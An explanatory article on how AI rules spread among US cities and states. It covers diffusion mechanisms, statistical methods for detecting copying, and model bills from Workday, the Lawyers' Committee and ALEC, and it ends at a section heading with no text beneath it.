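# How local and state AI rules spread: policy diffusion from below

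## What is policy diffusion, and what makes it bottom-up?

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's policy choices influence those that other governments make later. Political scientists have studied it among the American states since the first half of the twentieth century, tracing the spread of lotteries, death penalty laws, welfare benefits and smoking bans. Diffusion is bottom-up when it starts with cities, counties or states and moves sideways or upward, rather than down from a national or international authority. Artificial intelligence (AI) rules in the United States are a natural place to look for it. Congress had passed no significant AI legislation by March 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026), while lawmakers in all 50 states had introduced AI bills during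 2025 and 38 states had adopted some.

### Influence, resemblance and orders

The standard definition of policy diffusion comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*. They wrote about countries, and held that diffusion occurs when earlier choices elsewhere systematically influence a government's decisions. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, replaced "country" with "jurisdiction", meaning any government with its own power to make rules, so the definition now covers a county board.

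A legislature takes part in policy diffusion only if another government's example changed what it passed or when. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, use the term "spurious diffusion" for cases where many governments respond to the same pressure by separately adopting the same policy. For instance, chatbots reached schools everywhere at about the same time, so fifty state education departments could have written similar guidance without reading one another's. Telling real diffusion from spurious diffusion takes statistical tests, because both can produce the same rising curve of adoptions.

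Convergence is a separate concept. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, define it as the growing similarity of policies over time, whatever the cause, and they list independent problem-solving among the causes. They measure its degree by whether the spread between jurisdictions shrinks, and its direction by whether the average moves towards stricter or laxer rules. Suppose four states let police keep records of passing cars' number plates for 10, 30, 90 and 270 days, and ten years later the limits are 85, 90, 90 and 95. The states have converged and the average limit has tightened from 100 days to 90, but the two states that were most protective now let police keep records several times longer. A stricter average can therefore hide weaker rules in some states, which matters when judging whether copying waters rules down.

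Similar policies can also result from a shared order rather than copying. If a state legislature requires every city to publish a list of its AI tools, the lists will soon look alike even though no city has borrowed from another. For this reason, Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, would in principle leave top-down pressure out of the definition, though he discusses it because much of the literature includes it. Top-down pressure also belongs in any account of bottom-up diffusion, since a higher government can speed up or stop the spread of policies among lower ones.

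Once many cities have a rule, state lawmakers may feel less need to act (a "pressure valve"), or they may want to make the patchwork of local rules uniform (a "snowball"). Gilardi's 2016 article reports that for smoking laws, the pressure valve effect dominated in states whose legislatures had few resources, and the snowball effect dominated in states with more professional legislatures. The same article cites evidence that members of Congress are more likely to sponsor a national version of a policy their own state already has, though this effect fades at later stages of the legislative process.

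### Who makes the rules, and by what kind of act

The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states. Congress can override state law in the fields where it may legislate, but under the anti-commandeering doctrine it cannot order states to regulate. The Constitution does not mention cities, and *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that courts have therefore left each state to decide whether municipalities exist and what powers they have. Under Dillon's Rule, named after the nineteenth-century Iowa judge John F. Dillon, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those fairly implied by a grant, and those indispensable to the city's purposes. Courts resolve doubts against the city. Most states have softened this rule with "home rule" provisions, which can also cover counties and towns. The most common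 form lets a city legislate as broadly as the state legislature could, until the legislature overrides it. The same AI rule may therefore be lawful in one city but beyond the powers of a city in another state.

These governments act through instruments of very different weight:

- **State statute:** a law that the legislature passes and that binds people and firms across the state.
- **Ordinance:** a binding law of a city or county. In San Diego most ordinances need two hearings and take effect 30 days after final passage, according to the City of San Diego's *City Council Resolutions and Ordinances*.
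- **Resolution:** a formal statement of opinion or intention, which usually does not bind the public. In San Diego it takes effect the day it passes.
- **Executive order:** an instruction from a president, governor or mayor, chiefly to the agencies under that person's control.
- **Purchasing rule:** a condition on what a government itself may buy or use, such as a requirement that vendors disclose how their software was tested.

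Purchasing rules apply to private firms only when they sell to the government, but they are more legally secure than most other AI rules. President Trump's December 2025 order called for federal override of certain state AI laws but expressly left states their authority over their own use of AI, according to the Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy*.

A tally that counts AI committees alongside binding laws will mislead, because a committee imposes no duty on companies and a state that copies one has not copied a safeguard. *Regulating AI* (2026) counted 31 states that had set up AI committees by legislation or executive order, 18 of which had published reports. Committees may still matter a good deal, and the same study cites a finding that states with them were more likely to pass consumer protection laws.

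### Four mechanisms

**Learning** means using other governments' results to decide whether to adopt a policy. Officials may judge those results by whether the policy met its goals, how easy it was to run, or how its sponsors fared politically. A county board would be learning if it read a neighbouring county's audit of wrongful matches by facial recognition (software that matches a face in an image to identities in a database) and declined to buy the system.

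**Competition** shapes policy when governments fear losing employers, investment, shoppers, or tax revenue to a rival. For example, a state legislator might drop a mandatory audit of hiring software because employers were threatening to move to a neighboring state. Competition can also make rules stricter, since a jurisdiction with a large market can draw others up to its standard, and governments sometimes gain from matching each other.

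In **emulation**, also called imitation, officials copy a respected peer in order to resemble it. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, illustrate how this differs from learning with a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing somebody get burnt and another who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Emulation also shifts the burden of proof to a policy's opponents once the policy is seen as something serious governments have. A small town would be emulating if it copied a big city's AI ordinance word for word, including a clause on subway cameras, even though the town has no subway.

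**Coercion** is pressure from a stronger authority, through law or money. In the textbook American case, the threat of losing highway funds led states to raise their drinking ages. For AI, a 2025 proposal in Congress would have put states' money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme at risk if they kept enforcing their own AI rules. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Center for American Progress, 2025).

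In practice, learning, competition and emulation overlap. When a neighbouring city restricts smoking in restaurants, the competition for diners changes, and officials can both learn from the city's experience and copy its rule.

### Smoking rules in 675 cities

Shipan and Volden tried to distinguish the mechanisms of diffusion, and their study is still a good example of what such evidence can and cannot establish. They followed all 675 US cities with at least 50,000 residents in 2000, tracking three kinds of antismoking rule from 1975 to 2000: restrictions in government buildings, restrictions in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. For each type of rule, they recorded whether a city adopted its first such rule in a given year, and dropped the city from the data for that type once it had. They then estimated which circumstances raised or lowered the odds of adoption.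 They controlled for city size, income, education and form of government, and for the state's smoking rate, tobacco growing, lobbyists and politics, to avoid mistaking similar cities that acted independently for cities that copied one another.

| Mechanism | What stood in for it | Change in the odds of adoption, each mechanism tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population already under a similar local rule | 49% higher for a rise of ten percentage points |
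| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles lacking the rule, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had the rule | About three times as high |
| Coercion | A state law on the same subject | 26% lower |
| Coercion | A state law barring or limiting local rules | 94% lower |

With all four mechanisms in one model, each still had a detectable effect. The estimate for emulation shrank most, to less than half its earlier size, mainly because much of what had looked like copying the big neighbour was learning from cities across the state. The coercion estimates hardly changed.

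Shipan and Volden also used timing to check their findings. A government that copies a leader for appearance's sake should do so quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence about results, or a rival's advantage, stays relevant for years. They therefore replaced each measure with its value two years earlier. The emulation estimate dropped by nearly half and became barely distinguishable from zero, while the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

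City size made a large difference to imitation, learning and competition, but not to coercion. If the nearest larger neighbour had the rule, the odds of adoption rose by 59% for a city of 50,000 and by 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect reached zero at about 1.2 million residents. Larger cities learned more. Each additional percentage point of the state's population under similar rules raised the odds by 4.7% in the city of 500,000, against 3.2% in the city of 50,000. Competition affected only small cities. An equally large neighbour without the rule cut the odds by about 4.2% for a city of 50,000, and the effect was gone by a population of 147,000. State law held back large and small cities alike, contrary to what Shipan and Volden had expected.

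I'd be careful about one label here.

"Coercion" in this study means a state discouraging local action. The 26% drop after an ordinary state law may have happened partly because cities saw no need for a second rule, but the 94% drop is harder to explain that way. Shipan and Volden also cite North Carolina, where the legislature gave localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before a ban on new ones took effect. Localities passed 89 rules in those three months, compared with 16 in all the time before.

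Three features of Shipan and Volden's smoking study limit how far it applies to AI rules. First, it measures only the opportunity to learn, not learning itself. Shipan and Volden defend this substitute on the ground that smoking rules proved effective and cities rarely repealed them, but few AI rules have a record that would support the same assumption. Second, the study's three categories are broad, so a complete smoking ban in government offices and a limit on smoking in the corridors count as the same adoption. A city that copied a rule but dropped half its duties would count as a full adoption. Third, the study measures only whether cities adopted rules.

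### When a norm has spread

Adoption is the easiest thing to count, and Holzinger and Knill warn that it is "a poor predictor" of implementation. A norm has spread in the full sense only when three things have happened:

1. **Adoption:** another jurisdiction has passed the text, with its binding duties intact.
2. **Enforcement:** somebody with authority acts on it, for example by investigating a complaint, refusing a purchase or imposing a fine.
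3. **Changed conduct:** police forces, agencies or companies behave differently from how they would have behaved without the rule.

The adoption of a rule, its enforcement and its effect on practice each need separate evidence. An employer may stop using a hiring tool as soon as an ordinance passes, before any inspection, and a city may fine a vendor every year without changing what the vendor sells. A police department may also comply with a ban on owning facial recognition by asking a neighbouring department to run its searches, so the ban can spread without ending the practice.

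Bad policies can also diffuse. *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (Shipan and Volden, 2021) argues that good policies prevail when governments can observe experiments, have time to learn from them, and employ policymakers with the expertise and incentives to do so. Where policies are complex or expertise is limited, officials may instead adopt them through competition, emulation and coercion, and bad policies can spread as easily as good ones. AI rules are often complex, and many of the councils considering them are small.

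Governments can also copy each other's decisions to abandon a policy, and Gilardi notes that researchers can study this as diffusion in the same way as adoption. Something similar happened with smoking restrictions. While cities were copying them from one another, the tobacco industry was pressing state legislatures to pass preemption laws, which remove a lower government's power to regulate a subject, and these laws also became common.

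## How can researchers tell diffusion from coincidence?

Spurious diffusion, in which places respond separately to the same shock, can look just like copying. In a hypothetical example, legislators in fifty states never read each other's laws. Each state without a ban on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) in election advertising has a 2% chance of passing one each year. After three years, a scandal raises that chance to 30% for three years, and then it falls to 5%. On average, one state passes a ban in each of the first three years, then 14, 10 and 7 states do so, and after that fewer than one a year. The running total forms an S-shaped curve, which people often take as a sign of policy diffusion, although no state has influenced another.

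Telling diffusion from coincidence matters because states that copy an early law can adopt both its protections and its gaps. If each state is reacting to the same scandal on its own, the quality of the first law matters only where it applies.

### Patterns that appear without copying

Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) modeled this problem mathematically in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*. In their model, governments choose policies over two periods. They know where each policy stands ideologically, but at first they don't know how well it works. In one version, a government learns only from its own experience with a policy. In the other, it can also learn from other governments' experiments, so it may wait and let them take the risk.

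Governments acting independently can produce many of the same patterns as governments that influence one another. McCann (2014) explains why in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*. Some isolated governments would adopt early because they have strong interest groups or other reasons to act, which would make them look like leaders. Neighbours would adopt at similar times because they face similar pressures. Over more than two periods, the total number of adoptions could also follow an S-curve. Volden and colleagues therefore concluded that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

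Their model also points to four patterns that would be evidence of learning from others, which McCann sets out:

- States are more likely to adopt a policy that has succeeded elsewhere.
- Success matters most to ideologically moderate states, since strongly committed ones will adopt or refuse a policy almost regardless of its results.
- States with a moderate inclination to adopt become more likely to do so the longer other moderate states keep the policy.
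- States that abandon a policy resemble one another, rather than merely abandoning it at about the same time.

Most of these tests require data on how well a policy worked or how long states kept it. Researchers who study AI rules usually lack such data, so they must rely mainly on who adopted which rules and when.

### Event history analysis

Event history analysis, the design behind Shipan and Volden's study of smoking rules, estimates the chance that a place adopts a policy in a given year, given that it has not done so already. Each row of data covers one state in one year (a state-year), with an outcome of 1 if the state adopted the policy that year and 0 if it did not. The basic equation is:

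logit(h) = a + bX + cN

Here h is a state's chance of adopting that year, X stands for the state's own traits, such as its income and which party controls it, and N is the share of its neighbours that had already adopted. Researchers estimate a, b and c from the data. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(h / (1 − h)), which keeps h between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a and the state's own traits together come to −4, and that c is 2. The chance of adoption then depends on the neighbours as follows:

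| Share of neighbours that have adopted | logit(h) | Chance of adopting this year | Chance of adopting within ten years if the share stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 1.8% | 17% |
| Half | −3 | 4.7% | 38% |
| All | −2 | 11.9% | 72% |

A positive c can come from neighbours' influence or from a factor the researcher left out. Suppose neighbours have no effect and only party control matters. Democratic-run states have an 11.9% chance of adopting each year, and Republican-run states 1.8%. States often border others run by the same party, so Democratic-run states tend to have more neighbours that have already adopted.

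Suppose 100 state-years in which half the neighbours had adopted include 80 from Democratic-run states, while another 100 in which no neighbour had adopted include only 20. Democratic-run states adopt at 11.9% and Republican-run states at 1.8% whatever their neighbours have done, so the adoption rate will be 9.9% in the first group and 3.8% in the second. A researcher who leaves party control out of the equation will estimate c at about 2, although its true value is zero. Adding party control brings the estimate down to zero.

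Controlling for party can also hide real diffusion. If Democratic legislators copy laws from other Democratic-run states, the control for party will absorb some of the effect of copying. Researchers can therefore redefine a state's "neighbours" as the states most like it politically rather than those on its borders.

DellaVigna and Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, compared geographic and political closeness as predictors of adoption for 733 state policies adopted since the 1950s. Until 2000, the best predictor was whether nearby states had already adopted a policy. Since then, adoption by politically similar states has been by far the strongest predictor. DellaVigna and Kim tested several explanations for this shift. They found that politically similar states had not become more alike in crime, mortality or poverty, so shared needs were an unlikely cause.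 They also found that, in the last two decades, states where one party gained control of the governor's office and both legislative chambers became more likely to pass laws associated with that party, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones.

This is good evidence that party control itself changes what states pass, but it does not establish whether legislators copy allied states or follow a shared national programme. DellaVigna and Kim had neither the text of the laws nor a record of how the ideas spread, and they warn that most of their findings describe patterns rather than causes.

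Event history results can also change as more states adopt a policy. Mallinson and Jansa's *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (2025) examined 83 policies that at least 42 states had eventually adopted. It re-estimated the models as adoptions accumulated, and the size, direction and statistical significance of key results changed. One reason is that early adopters tend to follow regional leaders, while later ones respond more to the sense that a policy has become normal. Mallinson and a co-author first found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but that result disappeared in a later study with more adoptions.

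Mallinson and Jansa name AI policy as an area where researchers cannot easily tell which stage of diffusion they are observing. Some of the early studies they have reviewed for journals used only 8 to 12 adoptions. An estimate based on the first dozen states to pass an AI law may not apply to states that pass one later.

### Which states act on AI

Similar state AI laws may result from copying, but the main alternative explanation is that states with similar politics and resources do similar things. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, an analysis for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for state traits associated with legislative activity. They counted 385 AI bills, with at least one in every state. Their introduction dates the bills from January 2023 to October 2025, but the method section refers to the 2025 session.

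Denford and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of traits that states with the same outcome share, instead of estimating a separate effect for each trait. They considered the age of the population, income per head, poverty, the governor's party and the political leaning of the electorate. Two combinations went with many bills:

- **A younger population and a Democratic-leaning electorate**, as in Nevada and Virginia.
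- **High income and a Democratic governor**, as in Massachusetts and Connecticut.

California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fitted both. Low activity was associated with a Republican-leaning electorate, with an older and poorer population, or with an older population and a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues concluded that some states lack the capacity to legislate on AI and others oppose doing so.

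Their analysis did not include what neighbouring or allied states had already done, so it cannot rule out diffusion. Maryland and New Jersey may have many AI bills because their legislators borrow from one another, or because both states are wealthy and Democratic. The analysis does show that age, money and party can explain much of the variation among states without any copying. A study that claims to find diffusion in AI laws therefore needs to control for these factors.

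Wealth may matter more for AI rules than for other policies. DellaVigna and Kim found that, across 733 policies, larger and richer states were only slightly more likely to introduce new ones. AI rules may require more expertise than most, but the difference could also arise because Denford and colleagues counted bills while DellaVigna and Kim counted laws.

A trait that predicts many AI proposals in a state may not predict how many protections become law. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that richer states also had more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. Bills rarely passed in states with a weak business environment or few highly skilled workers. Passage rates also varied by subject. Of 114 bills on responsible governance, 44 (39%) had passed, compared with about 16% of bills on transparency and trust.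 Bills to protect individuals had the lowest rate.

Economic conditions can also lead states to act at the same time. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, a researcher who studied state adoptions from 2018 to 2022 reported that states were less likely to adopt AI policy when inflation or unemployment rose. The researcher thought this was because lawmakers did not want voters to blame them for job losses or a worse economy. Inflation usually rises in most states at once, so it could delay AI laws across the country, and a cluster of them could then pass when it eases, even if no state copied another.

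### Comparing pairs of states

Event history analysis usually sums up outside influence in a single number such as N. Dyadic analysis instead uses pairs of states to study when one moves towards the other's policy. Craig Volden adapted the method in 2006 from research on wars between countries. In the data structure explained in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* (Gilardi and Füglister 2008), each row is an ordered pair of states in one year, a possible receiver of a policy and a possible sender. The outcome is 1 if the receiver adopts a policy that the sender already had the year before, and 0 otherwise. Researchers can then ask which features of the receiver, the sender and their relationship make a 1 more likely.

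Volden used this method to study state health insurance programmes for children. States were more likely to make their programmes resemble those of states that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. This fits the first pattern in McCann's list and is stronger evidence of learning than geographic clustering.

Dyadic analysis can also track policies with several parts. One state may move closer to another on fines but further away on audits. Volden checked for such mixed changes by measuring the overall distance between two states' programmes. This helps researchers study dilution, which a simple record of adoptions does not show.

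Dyadic analysis can overcount copying or find it where there was none. Suppose that state A requires chatbots to identify themselves in 2021, B does so in 2023 and C in 2024. The method will record B moving towards A, and C moving towards both A and B. It therefore counts two adoptions as three apparent acts of copying, even if no legislator in B or C had heard of the earlier laws.

*Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) used algebra and simulations to show that the usual version of this design severely overstates copying. Early adopters are leaders by definition, so later adopters will seem to follow them even when they act independently. Boehmke's remedy is to keep only pairs in which the receiver could copy the sender. From 2022 to 2024, the three states form 18 ordered pairs, six for each year. Only six of these have a sender with a chatbot law and a receiver without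 one. Removing the other 12 reduces the bias but does not show whether C followed A, B or neither.

### Inferring a network from many laws

A single law gives little information about who follows whom, but a long series of laws gives more. Suppose the same three states have this record:

| Law | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on police facial recognition | 2019 | 2020 | Never |
| Limits on deepfakes in elections | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
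| Disclosure by chatbots | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Audits of hiring software | Never | 2022 | 2023 |

B could be the source of all three of C's laws, each after a one-year delay. A could be the source of only two of them, after longer delays. A could also be the source of three of B's four laws. The simplest network therefore runs from A to B and from B to C.

*Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2014) applies this reasoning on a large scale. Its algorithm treats each policy's adoptions as a branching tree and searches for ties between states that could explain many trees at once. A tie counts for less when the delay between adoptions is long. The paper covers 187 policies and draws a separate network for each year from 1960 to 2009. The version that best predicted later adoptions used the previous 35 years of laws and had 300 ties out of a possible 2,450. Only between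 10% and 20% of the ties connected states that shared a border.

Florida was one of the most frequent sources, though earlier rankings had placed it twelfth or thirteenth for innovation. It was often the first to adopt policies that New York and California never adopted, so other states that took up those policies could not have been following either one.

As a check, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for reports that a law was "modeled after" a named state's law. States with more ties to followers were also named in more of these reports, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation fell to about 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of New York and California. Adding each state's inferred sources to published event history models improved the fit for lotteries, casino gaming on tribal land and the death penalty, but not for smoking bans in restaurants.

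This is good evidence that the network reflects real influence between states. However, the network cannot show where a particular law came from. In the example, C usually follows B, but C may have taken its chatbot law from A or written it from scratch.

States that share traits can also appear to influence each other. When Desmarais and colleagues simulated adoptions that depended only on states' own characteristics, the networks the algorithm inferred still reflected those characteristics. B and C could therefore seem connected only because the same party runs both and B's legislature acts sooner. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* describes a newer method that estimates ties and controls for state traits together in one event history model, though unmeasured traits can still bias the results.

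Networks based on older policies may also be a poor guide to AI. Denford and colleagues placed Florida among the states with low AI activity, even though it led the general network for a decade.

### Finding out why a state copied

Statistics can show that states influence each other, but they rarely show why. Gilardi (2010) found that the evidence was usually too ambiguous to separate learning, competition and emulation. Part of the problem is that researchers use the same measure for different mechanisms. Gilardi notes in his 2012 review that some have used the share of earlier adopters to measure learning, while others have used it to measure the strength of a norm.

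To learn whether C copied B, and why, a researcher has to look at how C made its law. Four kinds of evidence help:

- **Drafts** show when a provision entered the bill and what legislators changed. A draft older than B's law rules out that law as its source. Comparing the wording of bills can reveal borrowing too.
- **Meetings** show that officials had a chance to exchange ideas. Andrew Karch's 2024 guide for the Center for the Study of Federalism describes how professional associations hold conferences and publish information about new programmes, and how officials carry ideas with them when they move to another state. Attendance alone does not prove that anybody used what they heard.
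- **Interviews** can bring out motives that no document records, but officials may prefer to say that they studied the evidence than that they followed a fashion.
- **Citations** of another state's law, in a bill or a committee report, show that its drafters knew about it. They may have added the reference after making up their minds.

Researchers can sometimes detect copying from a law's text. Gilardi recounts how Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that the Venezuelan law mentioned the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. These errors prove copying and suggest that nobody studied the policy closely, but they do not show why officials chose Mexico's law.

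Each mechanism should leave its own traces. These are the kinds of record that would point to one explanation over another for C's chatbot law:

| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learning | Committee staff ask B for complaint figures or costs, and then change the bill in response |
| Competition | Companies threaten to leave, and sponsors weaken the bill to match a rival state's |
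| Emulation | Sponsors cite B's reputation, ask nothing about results, and keep clauses that serve no purpose in C |
| Coercion | C's leaders amend the bill after federal officials threaten to withhold funds |

Unlike records, experiments can isolate a mechanism, because the researcher controls what officials see. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, researchers showed municipal officials descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures. Officials ideologically opposed to a policy were less willing to learn more about it, but they were more open when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Officials who would normally favour such a policy were less interested when it came from the opposing party. The experiment measured interest in learning rather than votes on real laws, but it suggests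 that copying between allied states can involve real learning, though only from places officials are willing to learn from.

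## How do model bills and model resolutions travel?

A model bill is a text that a company, campaign group or association writes for many legislatures to adopt or adapt. Adoption dates rarely show where a particular law came from, but states that use a model bill can copy its sentences into their own laws. Researchers can trace those sentences from one legislature to the next and check which duties were unchanged.

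### From a company's draft to a vote

Workday, a large supplier of human resources software, had a model bill on "automated decision tools" ready by early 2024. The term covers software that makes, or helps make, decisions about people, such as whom to hire. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, an investigation from March 2024, a draft marked confidential had apparently reached lawmakers and their aides in several states. Workday had a direct interest in the subject because a rejected job applicant was suing the company, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability, which Workday denied.

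A model bill needs a legislator to introduce it. Workday's lobbyist Chandler Morse told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that the company was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. Connecticut state senator James Maroney considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Washington state representative Clyde Shavers worked on a bill with Workday and other technology companies, and spoke to a California legislator who was introducing a similar one. In California, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quoted Morse in the press release for her own bill. None of the Maryland lawmakers had introduced a bill when The Record published its story.

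Between 8 January and 15 February 2024, legislators in New York, Washington, Rhode Island, Connecticut, Illinois and California introduced bills that closely resembled central parts of the draft. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois. If that is true, the wording reached those two states by another route, perhaps from one legislator to another.

One line appeared almost unchanged in bills in at least six states, limiting the rules to tools built, sold or modified to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it a loophole that swallows the entire law. An employer would judge for itself whether its software controlled a hiring decision or merely informed a manager. If it decided the manager was in control, none of the duties would apply, including the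 duty to tell applicants about the tool. The model bill also relied on companies' own impact assessments instead of independent audits and gave workers no right to sue, so an outsider would struggle to prove an employer wrong.

Workday defended the line as separating software that decides from software that advises an accountable human. It also pointed out that the California bill put the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance. Critics replied that such offices have too few people, and often too little expertise, to check every workplace. The dispute is over who verifies an employer's account of its own software. A well-staffed regulator that could demand records might limit the damage, but a state that copied the definition and left enforcement to a small office could end up exempting most employers.

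Sponsors adapt a draft to their own state by naming an enforcing agency, setting dates and adding exemptions. One automated-decision bill described in JD Supra's *Navigating Workplace AI Regulations* exempted organisations with fewer than 50 employees, unless their tool had affected more than 999 people in the previous year. Changing one sentence can exempt thousands of small employers from a law without altering the rest of the text.

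The bill then goes to a committee, whose members can hold hearings, amend it or leave it without a vote. If it survives, it needs a majority in each chamber and usually the governor's signature. Few AI bills get that far. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues counted 181 AI bills in state legislatures from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law (*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*). In 2024 Rhode Island legislators put an automated-decision bill on hold for further study, and similar bills stalled in Washington and Virginia, as JD Supra reported.

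The wording can also change from one attempt to the next. In May 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law on AI in employment. From October 2027 it will regulate employers that use automated tools as a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, according to LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators*. Software can be a substantial factor without controlling the outcome, so this test should reach more employers than Workday's would have.

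### Why legislators borrow text

Most state legislatures meet for only part of the year and many of their members have few staff, but writing an AI bill from scratch takes a lot of time and expertise. The sponsor has to define the technology, decide which organisations and decisions the law covers, and choose an enforcer. A single bill may contain several dozen definitions, many of which refer to one another (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*). A model bill's author has already done this work and often supplies expert witnesses too. Jarrell Cook, another Workday lobbyist, told Washington lawmakers that most of them had not run for office thinking about AI as often as the company does.

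Some legislators also want their laws to match. Shavers argued that legislatures should collaborate so that companies do not face conflicting rules in different states. Morse made the same argument in Maryland, saying that a common model would keep state regulation from collapsing under its own weight. Uniform rules lower the cost of compliance, but any flaw in the shared text, such as a weak definition, spreads to every state that adopts it.

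Legislators who copy definitions from another bill without checking them can also copy its drafting faults. Pham and colleagues mapped the definitions in the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 and found three that refer to one another in a circle. They note that such a circle may need only a small clarification, or may leave doubt about what a law covers, creating a loophole.

Legislatures with fewer resources seem likely to borrow more, but the available evidence on AI does not test this directly. Parinandi and colleagues included "legislative professionalism", a standard measure based on pay, session length and staff, in their models of state AI laws from 2018 to 2022. It did not predict whether a state would propose or adopt AI legislation. But this result does not show how much states borrow, because a poorly staffed legislature could pass as many AI laws as a well-staffed one while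 copying far more of the text. Testing this would require comparing the share of borrowed sentences in each state's bills with the staff available to write them.

Whoever has a text ready gains influence, and civil rights groups and unions prepare texts as well as companies. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released its Online Civil Rights Act in December 2023 as a model for legislators. *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), from a committee of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a trade union, contains principles, examples of good bills and advice for campaigners.

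Other model bills aim to reduce regulation. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that writes model bills for state legislators, finalised its Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in August 2024. The act creates a "regulatory sandbox". According to the Cato Institute, a company can apply for an agreement that eases state rules on its product for a set time, purpose and number of users. In return, the state learns which rules it needs. If a state adopts the bill, it counts as another state AI law, even though its main effect is to relax other laws.

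### Searching 1,804 bills for borrowed sentences

The Record's reporters compared bills by reading them, which becomes impractical when legislators introduce hundreds a year. Pham and colleagues from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) automated the comparison. They collected state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025 that contained terms such as "artificial intelligence", "facial recognition" or "automated decision system". They removed bills that mentioned such terms only in passing, along with budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, which are mostly in Spanish. This left 1,804 bills, with 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress.

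The team split each bill into sentences and kept those of at least ten words. A program then compared them with the sentences of three model bills and scored each pair using the partial fuzzy ratio. The score depends on how many character insertions and deletions it takes to turn one sentence into the other. If one sentence is longer, the program uses only the stretch of it that best matches the shorter one. A score of 100% means that this stretch is identical to the shorter sentence. The team called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80% or more.

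The method works well on a known case. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU both endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, which senators introduced in September 2024. The bill's sentences follow the Lawyers' Committee's model almost one for one and in the same order, but the bill omits the model's entire title on data security. Comparing the texts can therefore show which part of a model a sponsor dropped.

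Very few of the other bills passed the threshold:

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where legislators introduced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York, Washington |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | California, Illinois, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Washington |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

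These 25 matches make up 1.4% of the 1,804 bills. That share understates the role of the model bills in their own field, because most AI bills deal with other subjects, such as deepfakes, schools or task forces. Pham and colleagues placed 319 bills in a group on consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. Even if all 21 matches with the Workday and Lawyers' Committee texts belong to that group, they make up only 6.6% of it, and the rest did not resemble either model closely enough to count.

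The number of Workday-like bills fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and campaigns against the model may have contributed, but do not claim to have shown this. The early cut-off date probably explains only part of the fall, since all six bills that The Record identified in 2024 had appeared by mid-February. Matches with the Lawyers' Committee text rose from three to five, so legislators were not abandoning model bills in general. Sponsors may also have turned to Colorado's AI law, which was enacted in the meantime. With numbers this small, the decisions of four or five legislators could account for the whole change.

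The direction of copying is uncertain too. Three bills that resemble Workday's model date from 2023, before the model was public. Pham and colleagues do not know whether Workday had already shown its draft to the sponsors or had taken wording from their bills. Similarly, the Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, yet four similar bills date from that year. The model and those bills may share an older source, unless later amendments added the similar wording.

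The ACLU was not neutral, since it endorsed one of the matching bills and its lawyers had criticised Workday's model. But the team applied the same threshold to all three models, largely reproduced The Record's independent findings, and found an Oklahoma bill that the reporters had missed.

### What a text match cannot detect

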